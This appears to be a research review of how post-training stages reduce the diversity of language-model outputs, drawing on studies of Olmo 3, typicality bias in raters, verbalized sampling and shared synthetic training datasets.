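Karouzos and colleagues used Olmo 3 to separate the effects of the post-training stages, because its developers released a version of the model after each one. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions, with about 500 prompts for most tasks. Their main measure is the mean pairwise distance between 16 answers to a prompt. They removed the Think models' written reasoning before measuring, so the figures cover only the final answers.

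The Think and Instruct lines both go through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but with different data. Six other models, called RL-Zero, go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows how much diversity each stage removed or restored, as a percentage of the base model's diversity, and how much was left at the end.

| Task | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: left | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Instruct: left | RL alone: left |
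|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short news summaries (XSum) | −80 | −6 | +6 | 20 | −37 | −44 | 0 | 18 | 94 |
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | −64 | −6 | 0 | 30 | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45 | 95 |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | −56 | −6 | −1 | 37 | −49 | −9 | −4 | 37 | 100 |
| Contested questions (PRISM) | −75 | −3 | +1 | 22 | −65 | −11 | −1 | 22 | 95 |
| User requests (WildBench) | −52 | −2 | +6 | 52 | −61 | −2 | −1 | 35 | 89 |
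| Average of all 15 tasks | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 | 93 |

The Think line lost most of its variety at SFT. Its SFT answers came from two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, and Karouzos and colleagues think the student learned the narrow range of answers the two share. The Instruct line's SFT data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and left out the written reasoning.

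The Instruct line's 38 percent loss is the net effect of two rounds of SFT. The first was the Think model's own SFT, which left only 38 percent of the base model's diversity. The second, on the broader Instruct data, raised this to 62 percent. DPO then cut it to 39 percent and reinforcement learning to 34 percent. Nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data, so the experiment doesn't show how much variety that data alone would have removed.

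The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because the two datasets differ in other ways. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers who value variety to avoid learning from only one or two teachers, but they leave a direct test to future work. The Instruct data also didn't have the advantage on every benchmark. The Instruct line lost more variety at SFT than the Think line did on WildBench and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions.

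DPO removed about a tenth of the Think model's remaining variety and more than a third of the Instruct model's. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the Think model having little variety left. The preference data also differed, as the Instruct set added longer conversations and pairs judged by a GPT model.

Both lines ended with about a third of the base model's diversity, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when variety disappears but not how much is left. The two lines share a base model, an SFT stage and many of the preference prompts, so they are limited evidence for that conclusion.

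### Why reinforcement learning alone kept more

The RL-Zero models kept 93 percent of the base model's diversity on average, but they improved much less than Instruct and Think. They solved 50 to 61 percent of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model, 80 percent for Instruct and 93 percent for Think. An AI judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. They may have kept that diversity largely because they still behaved like the base model, so this result doesn't establish that reinforcement learning is harmless to variety.

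Some losses were also much larger than the average. On Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, three of the four main RL-Zero models kept only about half of the base model's diversity. One had trained on general chat, one on code and one on instructions with checkable requirements.

In the Instruct line, reinforcement learning removed 37 percent of the base model's diversity on GSM8K. The reward there favors correct answers, and the model could earn it most reliably by settling on one way to solve each problem.

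### How training narrows a distribution

SFT also teaches a model how often each kind of answer appears. If nine in ten training answers suggest a cat, a model that learns perfectly will suggest a cat nine times out of ten.

Preference optimization can go further than its data. Skobelev and colleagues give the standard formula for the model that it aims to produce:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

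where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose a model suggests a cat and a goldfish equally often, and the reward for the cat is one point higher. With β at 1, the ideal result is a cat 73 percent of the time. With β at 0.25, it is 98 percent. A mild preference can therefore remove nearly all the variety, even if nobody considers a goldfish a bad answer. If raters have a typicality bias, the familiar answers are the ones that gain.

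Karouzos and colleagues use similar reasoning to explain why DPO changed the Think model so little. If the preferred and rejected answers are both close to what the model already produces, training has little difference to learn from. They suggest that the later reinforcement learning restored some variety because it had no penalty for moving away from the starting model. They did not test either explanation.

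### The same question in OLMo 2

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured diversity in the previous generation of the model by how surprising each new answer was after the earlier ones, using ten answers to each prompt. Diversity fell from the base model to SFT, again with DPO and again with reinforcement learning, as the researchers had predicted before running the test.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found the same ordering with a stricter task. They told a model to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and repeated the request 200 times. They measured the total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change to match the stated probabilities. Averaged over five targets, the distance was 0.236 for the OLMo 2 base model, 0.321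 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning.

Two further tests suggest that post-training itself is responsible. Jang and colleagues added different fractions of the weight change between the OLMo 2 base and its SFT version to the base, and the error grew with the fraction. They also compared two models made from the Qwen 2.5 base. The error was 0.203 for the base and 0.540 for the Instruct version, but 0.168 for a version that Alibaba had trained further on code and other non-instruction text, so more training doesn't necessarily make a model a worse sampler.

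A model can miss a target by being too random as well as by varying too little, so the error reflects both. On the 70–30 target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was closer than its base. But in all three families tested, the instruction-tuned version had a higher average error than the base, including in Mistral's, whose published recipe has SFT but no reinforcement learning from human feedback.

### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

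Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among only the correct answers on six tasks with checkable answers. On GSM8K, the mean pairwise distance between all answers fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the Think model. Among correct answers, it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, a drop about 70 percent as large.

Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat different figures for the share of the lost variety that reflects narrowing among correct answers: 83 percent on IFEval, 57 to 64 percent on mathematics, 38 percent on the coding test MBPP and under 10 percent on another coding test, HumanEval. The averages in their table imply higher shares for several tasks, including about 65 percent for the Think model on MBPP. Both sets of figures rank the tasks in the same order, so the harmless share clearly depends on the task, but its exact size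 is uncertain.

The HumanEval figure is the least reliable because the base model solved only 1.6 percent of the problems on the first attempt and 14 percent within 16 attempts. Its variety among correct answers is therefore measured only on the few problems it solved at least twice, while the variety of the post-trained models is measured on nearly the whole test.

Losing variety makes it less useful to ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. On GSM8K, this method raised the base model's accuracy from 56 to 80 percent, but the Think model's only from 93.0 to 93.4 percent, because its 16 answers were almost the same. Asking again also won't help if a model has settled on a popular misconception. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite such misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered accuracy.

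In story writing, variety also fell as quality rose. The base model gave 6.9 effective answers per prompt and the finished models gave 2.6, but an AI judge preferred the finished models' stories 97 percent of the time.

### Contested questions

Variety fell by one of the largest amounts on PRISM, a set of prompts that includes many contested, value-laden topics. The mean pairwise distance dropped from 0.408 in the base model to 0.091 in Think and 0.090 in Instruct, a 78 percent decrease in both. Most of the decrease happened at SFT.

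Karouzos and colleagues link the Think model's loss of variety to its two teachers, which they say can't represent the range of perspectives that prompts about values require. The Instruct model was trained on broader data and ended with similarly little variety, so the number of teachers can't be the whole explanation. The Think model also lost 80 percent of its variety on short news summaries, where a narrow range of answers matters much less, so the loss isn't specific to values.

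These figures also don't show which opinions disappeared. Some of the base model's variety may have come from wandering off the subject. Karouzos and colleagues point out that a model could keep varied wording while losing viewpoints, or sound repetitive while keeping the viewpoints that matter most. Finding out which opinions were lost would require labeling the stance each answer takes, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

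### Whether variety can come back without retraining

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes made when the model is in use, without retraining, cannot restore the lost variety by themselves. They base this on one test, in which they inserted an empty reasoning section to make the Think models skip the written reasoning. On most tasks, the answers did not become more varied. The mean distance went from 0.091 to 0.102 on PRISM and stayed at about 0.05 on GSM8K.

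The paper states that skipping the reasoning never restored diversity, but its figures for summaries contradict this. The last two columns show how often an AI judge preferred the Think model's summary to a reference summary.

| Summaries | Diversity: base | Diversity: Think | Diversity: Think without reasoning | Preferred: Think | Preferred: Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
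| News (CNN/DailyMail) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| Short news summaries (XSum) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

When the model summarized Reddit posts, skipping the reasoning restored more than four-fifths of the lost diversity. The summaries also got much worse, so this is hardly a useful fix, but it shows that the finished model could still produce varied output.

Other methods may do better. Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe a distribution in a single response instead of sampling from it one answer at a time, and the average error on the five targets fell from 0.52 to 0.03. This result is less impressive because the prompt stated the probabilities, so the model mainly had to repeat them.

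Their test on opinion surveys is more informative. They took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and had GPT-4o answer each one as 100 different people of varying age, race, sex, education, income and party. The total variation distance from the real results was 0.46, compared with 0.22 when they asked the model once for the share of the population choosing each option. GPT-4o may have seen some of the survey results in training, but either way it had information about the variety of human opinion that its individual answers didn't reflect. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls also cut the first method's error by 21 percent.

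So prompting can sometimes counteract the collapse. But these results cover multiple-choice questions, and don't show that a similar request would produce a wider range of stories or advice.

### A preference that appeared in one line only

Preference optimization can also change which outcomes a model favors. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) used open models to repeat a coin-flip test that Marks and colleagues had run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the test, a model predicts whether a user's coin toss will select a harmless task or a harmful one. Nguyen paired ten harmless tasks with ten harmful ones and wrote four versions of each pair to cancel out any bias toward "heads" or the first task. The score is the average probability the model gives the harmless result minus the average it gives the harmful one, so a neutral predictor scores 0.

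Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct scored about the same as its base after SFT, then its score jumped at DPO. Olmo 3 32B Think, which has the same base and also went through DPO, stayed near the base model's score at every stage. Nguyen attributes the difference to the preference data. The Instruct pairs rank chat responses, so they reward good conduct as an assistant, while the Think pairs contrast a strong reasoner with a weak one.

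The two lines also had different SFT data, so the experiment doesn't prove that the preference pairs were the cause. And the test measures how far a preference has spread into the model's predictions about the user, not how the assistant behaves. When Nguyen asked six post-trained models from other families directly which task they would prefer, they chose the harmless task every time. The Olmo Think model might well do the same, in which case users would see little difference.

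The strength of the bias varied widely among those other families, although nearly all their base models were close to neutral. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave the harmless result a probability of about 54 percent, and Qwen 2.5 14B Instruct gave it about 83 percent. In most families, larger models had a stronger bias.

### Predicting what people do

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata et al., 2026) compares base and post-trained models on how well they predict human choices. Its dataset, Psych-201, contains transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 25.9 million responses. In one experiment, people press one key if a string such as "seaplane" is an English word and another if it isn't. A model scores well if it gives a high probability to what each person did.

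This score penalizes a model for being too certain. Suppose 70 percent of people choose A and 30 percent choose B. A model that gives A a 70 percent probability has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives A 99 percent has 1.39, although both correctly give A the higher probability.

Across the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the base model beat its post-trained version in almost every direct comparison. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-tuned models and 0.14 for reasoning models. It grew with each generation of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.04 in Qwen 2.5, 0.13 in Qwen 3 and 0.16 in Qwen 3.5, while the base models improved.

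Lost variety only partly explains why post-trained models match human choices less well. Binz and colleagues found that these models also named the most common human choice less often than before post-training, which wouldn't happen if they had only become more certain. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the errors and shortcuts typical of people. Itzhak and colleagues found in 2024 that instruction tuning often strengthened such errors, but they studied older models with less post-training.

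Giving the models facts about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, made almost no difference to their predictions for individuals. Further training on human behavior did help. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on part of the same data, predicted choices better than before fine-tuning, even in experiments it had not seen, by 0.28 standard deviations on average.

### Fine-tuning that adds variety

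Skobelev and colleagues make the more general argument that SFT has no built-in tendency to reduce variety. They measure the chance that two independent answers to the same question match, and divide the model's figure by the figure for people:

collision ratio = chance that two model answers match / chance that two human answers match.

If people split 70–30 between two options, two people picked at random agree 58 percent of the time. If a model's answers split 95–5, two of them match 90.5 percent of the time, which is 1.56 times the rate for people. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a higher ratio means they are less varied.

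They fine-tuned four small models from Google and Alibaba on answers to three large opinion surveys, two American and one international. Before this training, three of the models had typical ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. With more than about 3,000 examples, all four models had ratios within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. The smaller Alibaba model started closest to 1, but training it on a small number of examples from one American survey raised its ratio to 2.22 before more data brought it back down.

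Before fine-tuning, the two Alibaba models wrote more varied programs than people had written for the same problems, and the two Google models wrote less varied ones. Fine-tuning on the human programs moved all four models closer to the human level, so variety fell in the Alibaba models and rose in the Google models.

Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can differ from that of its target:

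|model's chance of a match − target's chance of a match| ≤ √(KL divergence of the model from the target).

If the divergence is 0.01, the two probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. A model that has learned its examples closely must therefore give answers about as varied as those examples. This fits the Olmo 3 results, where SFT on answers from two teachers removed most of the variety and SFT on broader data restored some of it.

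A model can match the amount of variety in human answers without matching the opinions. If people split 70–30 and a model splits 30–70, the ratio is still 1. All four models were already instruction-tuned, so the study shows that SFT can restore variety after post-training has reduced it, but not what the same data would do to a base model. The study also needed human answers to the kind of question being tested, which are much harder to collect for open-ended conversation than for a survey.

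### Narrowing toward different answers

Two models can both lose variety without becoming alike. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78 percent of calls. Five other families of instruction-tuned models also had strong favorites, but only one of them shared GPT-4o's. The other four favored 73, 47, 53 and 1.

Most of the other experiments can't show whether models settle on the same answers or different ones. Karouzos and colleagues calculated distances only between answers from the same model. On PRISM, Think and Instruct have almost identical scores of 0.091 and 0.090, but they would have had the same scores if they had settled on opposite answers to every question.

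## Raters' preference for the typical answer

Typicality bias, the tendency of human raters to prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers, may influence which answers a narrowed model settles on. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that this bias would narrow a model's answers even if the reward model and the training method were perfect.

The idea that raters prefer typical answers comes from psychology. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. Someone comparing two jokes about coffee might therefore pick the one that resembles jokes they already know, even if it is no funnier.

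### Measuring the bias

To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use the probability that a base model gives to an answer, since a base model has learned from a vast amount of text what people usually write. They applied this to HelpSteer, a public dataset in which human raters scored each answer separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, and calculated the average log-probability per token of every answer under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. Then they estimated α, the strength of the bias, from

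log-odds that raters find answer 1 more helpful = α × (average log-probability of answer 1 − average log-probability of answer 2).

The estimates were 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07, where 0 would mean that familiarity made no difference. Zhang and colleagues report odds rather than how often raters chose the likelier answer. An answer one standard deviation likelier than its rival had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher helpfulness score, so it would get the higher score about 59 percent of the time.

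Two answers with equal correctness scores can still differ in quality, and both can be wrong. The more likely answer may be clearer or more complete, which would give raters a good reason to prefer it. The estimate of α therefore probably reflects some real differences in quality.

Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 pairs from each of four other preference datasets and scored them with five smaller models. The preferred answer was the one the models rated as more likely in 54 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. This is weaker evidence of a human bias, because the pairs were not matched on correctness and a garbled answer is both worse and less predictable. GPT-4 also labeled one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, and another mixes labels from different sources, so only two of the four have labels from human raters alone.

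### From a biased reward to a narrower model

Suppose that the reward for an answer is

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability) + noise,

where the noise depends only on the prompt. The preference-optimization formula from the previous section multiplies an answer's base probability by exp(reward / β). The typicality term then contributes exp(α × log(base probability) / β), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. The noise is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels out. This leaves

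new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

If several answers are equally good, the quality term also cancels out, and their new probabilities are proportional to their base probabilities raised to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the answer the base model made most likely gains probability at the expense of the others. Zhang and colleagues compare this to lowering the temperature.

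It is unclear how large γ is in practice. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For a 200-token answer, the total is 200 times the average, so an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to about 0.003 in the formula. If β is 0.1, γ is then about 1.03, compared with 6.7 if 0.57 goes into the formula directly. A power of 1.03 is roughly equivalent to lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.97, which hardly anyone would notice. For a five-token answer, γ would be about 2.1. The measured bias could therefore narrow short answers, such as a suggested pet, much more than stories.

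### Whether the bias makes models alike

Zhang and colleagues discuss variety within one model, but their formula also has consequences for differences between models. Suppose two base models can each give three equally good answers, and γ is 10. The probabilities in the table are invented. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities.

| | Model A | Model B | Distance |
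|---|---|---|---|
| Same favorite, before training | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Same favorite, after training | 0.994, 0.006, <0.001 | 0.980, 0.017, 0.003 | 0.014 |
| Different favorites, before training | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Different favorites, after training | 0.786, 0.207, 0.007 | 0.207, 0.786, 0.007 | 0.58 |

For example, model A's first answer in the top row has a probability of 0.50, and 0.50 to the power 10 is about 0.00098. The same calculation gives 0.0000059 for the second answer and 0.0000001 for the third. Dividing each result by the sum of all three gives the probabilities in the second row.

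Both pairs of base models start equally far apart. The pair with the same most likely answer ends up nearly identical, while the other pair ends up giving mostly different answers. By this formula, typicality bias makes models alike only where their base models already have the same most likely answer. Even then, a weak bias can make them differ more. The first pair's distance rises to 0.10 at a power of 3 and falls below the original 0.05 only at a power of about 7.

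The second pair separates because the formula measures familiarity by each model's own base. But human raters have their own sense of what is familiar, and several developers may train on the same ratings. If so, both models' base probabilities for each answer are multiplied by the same factor. Suppose raters find the three answers familiar in the proportions 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and this familiarity is raised to the power 9 (α/β in the case above). The two models with different favorites would then be only 0.003 apart, because both would almost always give the answer most familiar to raters.

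We can't tell from HelpSteer which version is closer to the truth. Its raters favored answers that were more likely under both Llama and GLM. This could be because the two base models agree about what is typical, or because both approximate what people find familiar. If developers use similar raters, the bias could make their models more alike than the formula suggests.

### Asking for answers with probabilities

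Zhang and colleagues propose a prompting method called verbalized sampling to recover lost variety. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, a user asks for, say, five jokes with the probability of each. The user can also get less typical answers by asking for responses with probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.10.

The reasoning is that a narrowed model still gives its most typical response, but the typical response to a request for a distribution is a spread of answers. A model that nearly always names California when asked for a US state can still list many states with plausible probabilities. Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the states, averaged over ten trials, came close to how often the states appear in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text.

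The theory behind this is weaker than the example. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list of answers with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution if the stated probabilities are right, but not that a model will state the right ones. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) notes that Zhang and colleagues checked the probabilities on closed sets of answers, such as states, countries and programming languages. There is no complete list of the stories a model could write.

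On poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. They measured diversity as the mean pairwise distance between embeddings, which can rise much more than the number of ideas does, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors. Human judgments are therefore a useful check. Thirty people rated 90 pairs of outputs for each task from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

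| Task | One answer per request | A list of answers | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a list produced almost all the improvement. For poems and stories, asking for probabilities added more than asking for a list did, though the differences were only about a third of a point.

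Verbalized sampling also worked on Tülu 3 70B, a model whose training stages are public. When the researchers asked for one poem at a time, the diversity score was 45.4 percent for the base model and 10.8 percent after DPO. With verbalized sampling it was still about 30 percent. According to an AI judge, the basic method lowered quality somewhat, more so in smaller models, but versions that had the model reason first or spread the requests over several turns improved quality in larger ones.

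Variety can be useful beyond creative writing. Zhang and colleagues had two models write 1,000 mathematics questions with each prompting method, then fine-tuned three small models on each set. Without this training, the small models averaged 32.8 percent on three mathematics tests. Their average fell to 30.6 percent with questions requested one at a time, which were repetitive, but rose to 34.3 percent with questions requested as lists and 36.1 percent with basic verbalized sampling.

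### Later tests of the method

Later work questions whether the probabilities are necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with simply asking a model for all the answers it could give, and found that verbalized sampling did about as well or worse. On a set of simple questions, with up to 100 answers allowed, the two methods had these coverage scores:

| Prompt | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
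|---|---|---|
| Ask for all answers, in the user's message | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Ask with probabilities, in the user's message | 93.8% | 87.2% |
| Ask for all answers, in the system prompt | 83.0% | 76.3% |
| Original verbalized sampling, in the system prompt | 89.3% | 77.6% |

For GPT-4o, the position of the instruction mattered more than whether it mentioned probabilities. The original verbalized sampling prompt did better than a plain request in the same position but worse than a plain request in the user's message. The questions had many short answers, so the result may not apply to poems or stories.

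Jang and colleagues found something similar when they told GPT-4o which distribution to follow. A list of example draws came as close to the target as a list of probabilities did. Zhang and colleagues argue that a list can at best give each item the same weight, but their proof assumes that no item appears twice. A list that repeats common answers can represent unequal probabilities.

Which method works better also depends on what a model has been trained to do. On nine tasks in *BehaviorBench* (2026), models tended to match human behavior better when they stated a distribution of answers than when researchers sampled answers one at a time. Centaur, which was fine-tuned on psychology experiments, was an exception, ranking second when sampled and last when asked to state the distribution.

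Verbalized sampling also doesn't take earlier requests into account, so repeating a request may produce the same five varied answers. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, studied this problem with character names that keep recurring in AI-written stories, such as Elara and Elias. They had 20 models write stories with placeholders for the names and then propose several sets of names with probabilities. This cut repetition of names by 89 percent on average. Adding a counter that penalized names already used in other stories raised the reduction to 95 percent. The study covers only names, and stories with different names can still have the same plot.

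The success of verbalized sampling doesn't confirm that typicality bias caused the loss of variety, because a prompt that brings out answers a model can still give would work no matter what had suppressed them. A direct test would train one copy of a model on ordinary preference data and another on data with the bias removed, but Zhang and colleagues' main experiments vary the prompts, not the preference data.

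### Other causes of narrowing

Their own figures for Tülu 3 suggest that typicality bias is at most part of the explanation. With one poem per request, diversity fell from 45.4 to 20.8 percent by the end of SFT, before any rater had compared two answers for the model. That drop is about 70 percent of the total loss up to DPO. The bias could still have entered indirectly if the SFT answers came from assistants that had already been through preference training.

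The optimization method can also narrow a model's range of answers, whatever raters prefer. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty for departing from the starting model, even the ideal result of training can be concentrated on a few answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to the goal of maximizing the average reward. If suggesting a cat earns a reward of 1.1 and suggesting a goldfish earns 1.0, a model gets the highest average by always suggesting the cat. The penalty counteracts this pressure but doesn't remove it. The researchers propose dividing each reward by the answer's current probability, so that rare answers earn more. The ideal model would then suggest the cat 52 percent of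 the time.

*Expected Return* and the typicality account agree on what a penalty of this kind can do. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the penalty keeps the probability of every answer the starting model could give above zero, so the model never collapses completely. This may not help much in practice, since the remaining probability can be as small as the roughly one in 10,000 for model A's third answer in the first worked case above.

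In *Echo Chamber* (2025), researchers pretrained small models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on known mixtures of mathematical text. Reinforcement learning then amplified one pattern from the mixture and suppressed the others. The training used mathematical problems rather than people's preferences, so it shows that narrowing can happen without raters who favor the typical answer.

Another possible cause is the use of one reward for all raters. Suppose that 60 percent of raters prefer a formal answer and 40 percent a casual one, and that the model starts out giving each half the time. A reward model that fits these choices scores the formal answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 0.1, the ideal result is a formal answer 98 percent of the time, although only 60 percent of raters prefer it. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that combining raters with different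 criteria amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by how they fare against all the others and can pick a winner that no rater considers best.

If most raters happened to prefer conventional answers, this mechanism would look much like typicality bias in HelpSteer. Unlike typicality bias, though, the majority's taste will push different developers' models toward the same answers if the developers all collect ratings from similar groups of people, even when the base models' most likely answers differ.

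AI judges have largely replaced people in some open recipes, and they seem to have a stronger version of the same bias. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models as judges and found that they scored low-perplexity text (text that a model finds predictable) higher than human evaluators did, whether or not the judges had written it. The paper concludes that models favor their own writing because it is familiar to them.

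Familiarity probably doesn't fully explain why judges favor their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' scores for their own and others' answers among the quarter of texts that each judge found most predictable. A ratio of 1 would mean no favoritism. The ratio was 1.48 on a coding test and 1.03 on a health test, so the judges still favored their own code when the alternatives were also highly predictable. Recognition also seemed to matter, because favoritism was much stronger for answers that the judges identified as their own.

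How much assistants differ depends partly on whether their developers use the same judge. A judge's preferences act like the shared sense of familiarity in the earlier calculation, so several models trained on GPT-4's ratings, such as those in UltraFeedback, would move toward answers that are typical for GPT-4. If each developer uses its own model as the judge, each assistant may instead drift toward its own developer's style.

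## Shared synthetic training data across open models

Developers often train open models on the same public post-training datasets, and OpenAI's models wrote or scored much of the text in them. Developers who start from different base models may therefore train their assistants on many of the same answers, or on ratings from a single judge model.

### What the datasets contain

The table describes five datasets that appear often in research on open models. The figures come from *TAGCOS* (2024) for Alpaca, *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?* (2024) for ShareGPT, *WILDCHAT-50M* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) for WildChat, *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) for UltraFeedback, and *Fixing It in Post* (2025) for the Tülu 3 mix.

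| Dataset | Size | Contents | Who wrote or rated the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (GPT-4 version) | 52,002 examples | Instructions with answers | OpenAI's Davinci-003 and GPT-4 |
| ShareGPT | About 160,000 examples | Conversations that users posted online | ChatGPT |
| WildChat | 1 million conversations | Chats with people who agreed to share them | GPT-3.5 (76%) and GPT-4 (24%) |
| UltraFeedback | 255,864 answers to 63,967 prompts | Answers with scores and comments | 17 models wrote the answers, GPT-4 scored them |
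| Tülu 3 SFT mix | 939,344 examples | A selection from more than 20 sources | A mixture of people and models |

The datasets also overlap. Cui and colleagues took 20,000 of their prompts from ShareGPT, and the Tülu 3 mix includes material from both UltraFeedback and WildChat. *The PLLuM Instruction Corpus* (2025) lists further cases, including OpenHermes, which contains part of ShareGPT, and Infinity Instruct, which samples from OpenHermes. A developer can therefore train on ShareGPT conversations without choosing that dataset.

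Developers sometimes reuse only the prompts. For the preference data of its 70-billion-parameter model, *Tulu 3* (2024) took 82,783 WildChat prompts that it had not used for SFT and had models write new answers. Models trained on the same prompts but different answers learn to handle the same requests, possibly in different ways.

Olmo 3's post-training data build on the Tülu datasets. *Alignment Pretraining*, which reused the Instruct model's data, reproduces a breakdown by source in which WildChat accounts for about 14 percent of the SFT examples and 20 percent of the preference pairs.

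It is hard to say how many released models have used each dataset. *Datasets for Large Language Models* (2024) surveyed 103 instruction datasets and found that developers most often build them by having a model write the examples, but it did not count the models trained on them. Some datasets are reused for years. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) still used UltraFeedback, which dates from 2023, as a baseline.

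UltraFeedback passes on GPT-4's judgment more than any one model's writing. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Developers commonly turn these scores into pairs by taking the best-scoring of a prompt's four answers as preferred and a random one of the other three as rejected, according to *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025). *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on answers from only the strongest, middling or weakest of the 17 models that wrote them, and overall performance hardly changed. GPT-4's ratings therefore seem to matter more than which model wrote the answers, at least for performance.

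To keep the scores from favoring one style, Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same series, so that a given style would appear in both good and bad answers. But at least seven of the 17 models were OpenAI's own or were trained on OpenAI models' output (Vicuna, Alpaca and three versions of WizardLM). Since Cui and colleagues picked four models at random for each prompt, about nine in ten prompts would have at least one answer from this group.

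### How a teacher's style reaches its students

In 2023 several groups tried to match ChatGPT cheaply by fine-tuning open base models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested how well this worked for models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, trained on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, much of it from ShareGPT. The table compares these models' answers with ChatGPT's. The last column shows how closely ChatGPT matched itself when asked the same question again, which is roughly the best an imitator could do.

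| Measure | Base LLaMA | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT asked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

The imitators also wrote less toxic text and learned to decline to answer much as ChatGPT does. Human raters rated about 70 percent of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the imitators did not gain ChatGPT's knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31.

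Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a group whose base model is as capable as a rival's can easily copy the rival's persona. They did not test that case directly, because their models were much weaker than ChatGPT's base model. Still, if a persona transfers well between unequal models, it should transfer at least as well between similar ones.

More recently, Feuer and Hegde collected new answers to WildChat's prompts from more than 50 open models, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Base on answers from different teacher models. The table shows formatting counts for two teachers and the student trained on each, based on their answers to 80 test prompts.

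| Formatting | Qwen 2.5 72B | Its student | Llama 3.3 70B | Its student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold passages | 741 | 808 | 406 | 331 |
| Bulleted lists | 230 | 260 | 116 | 109 |
| Third-level headings | 135 | 149 | 22 | 32 |
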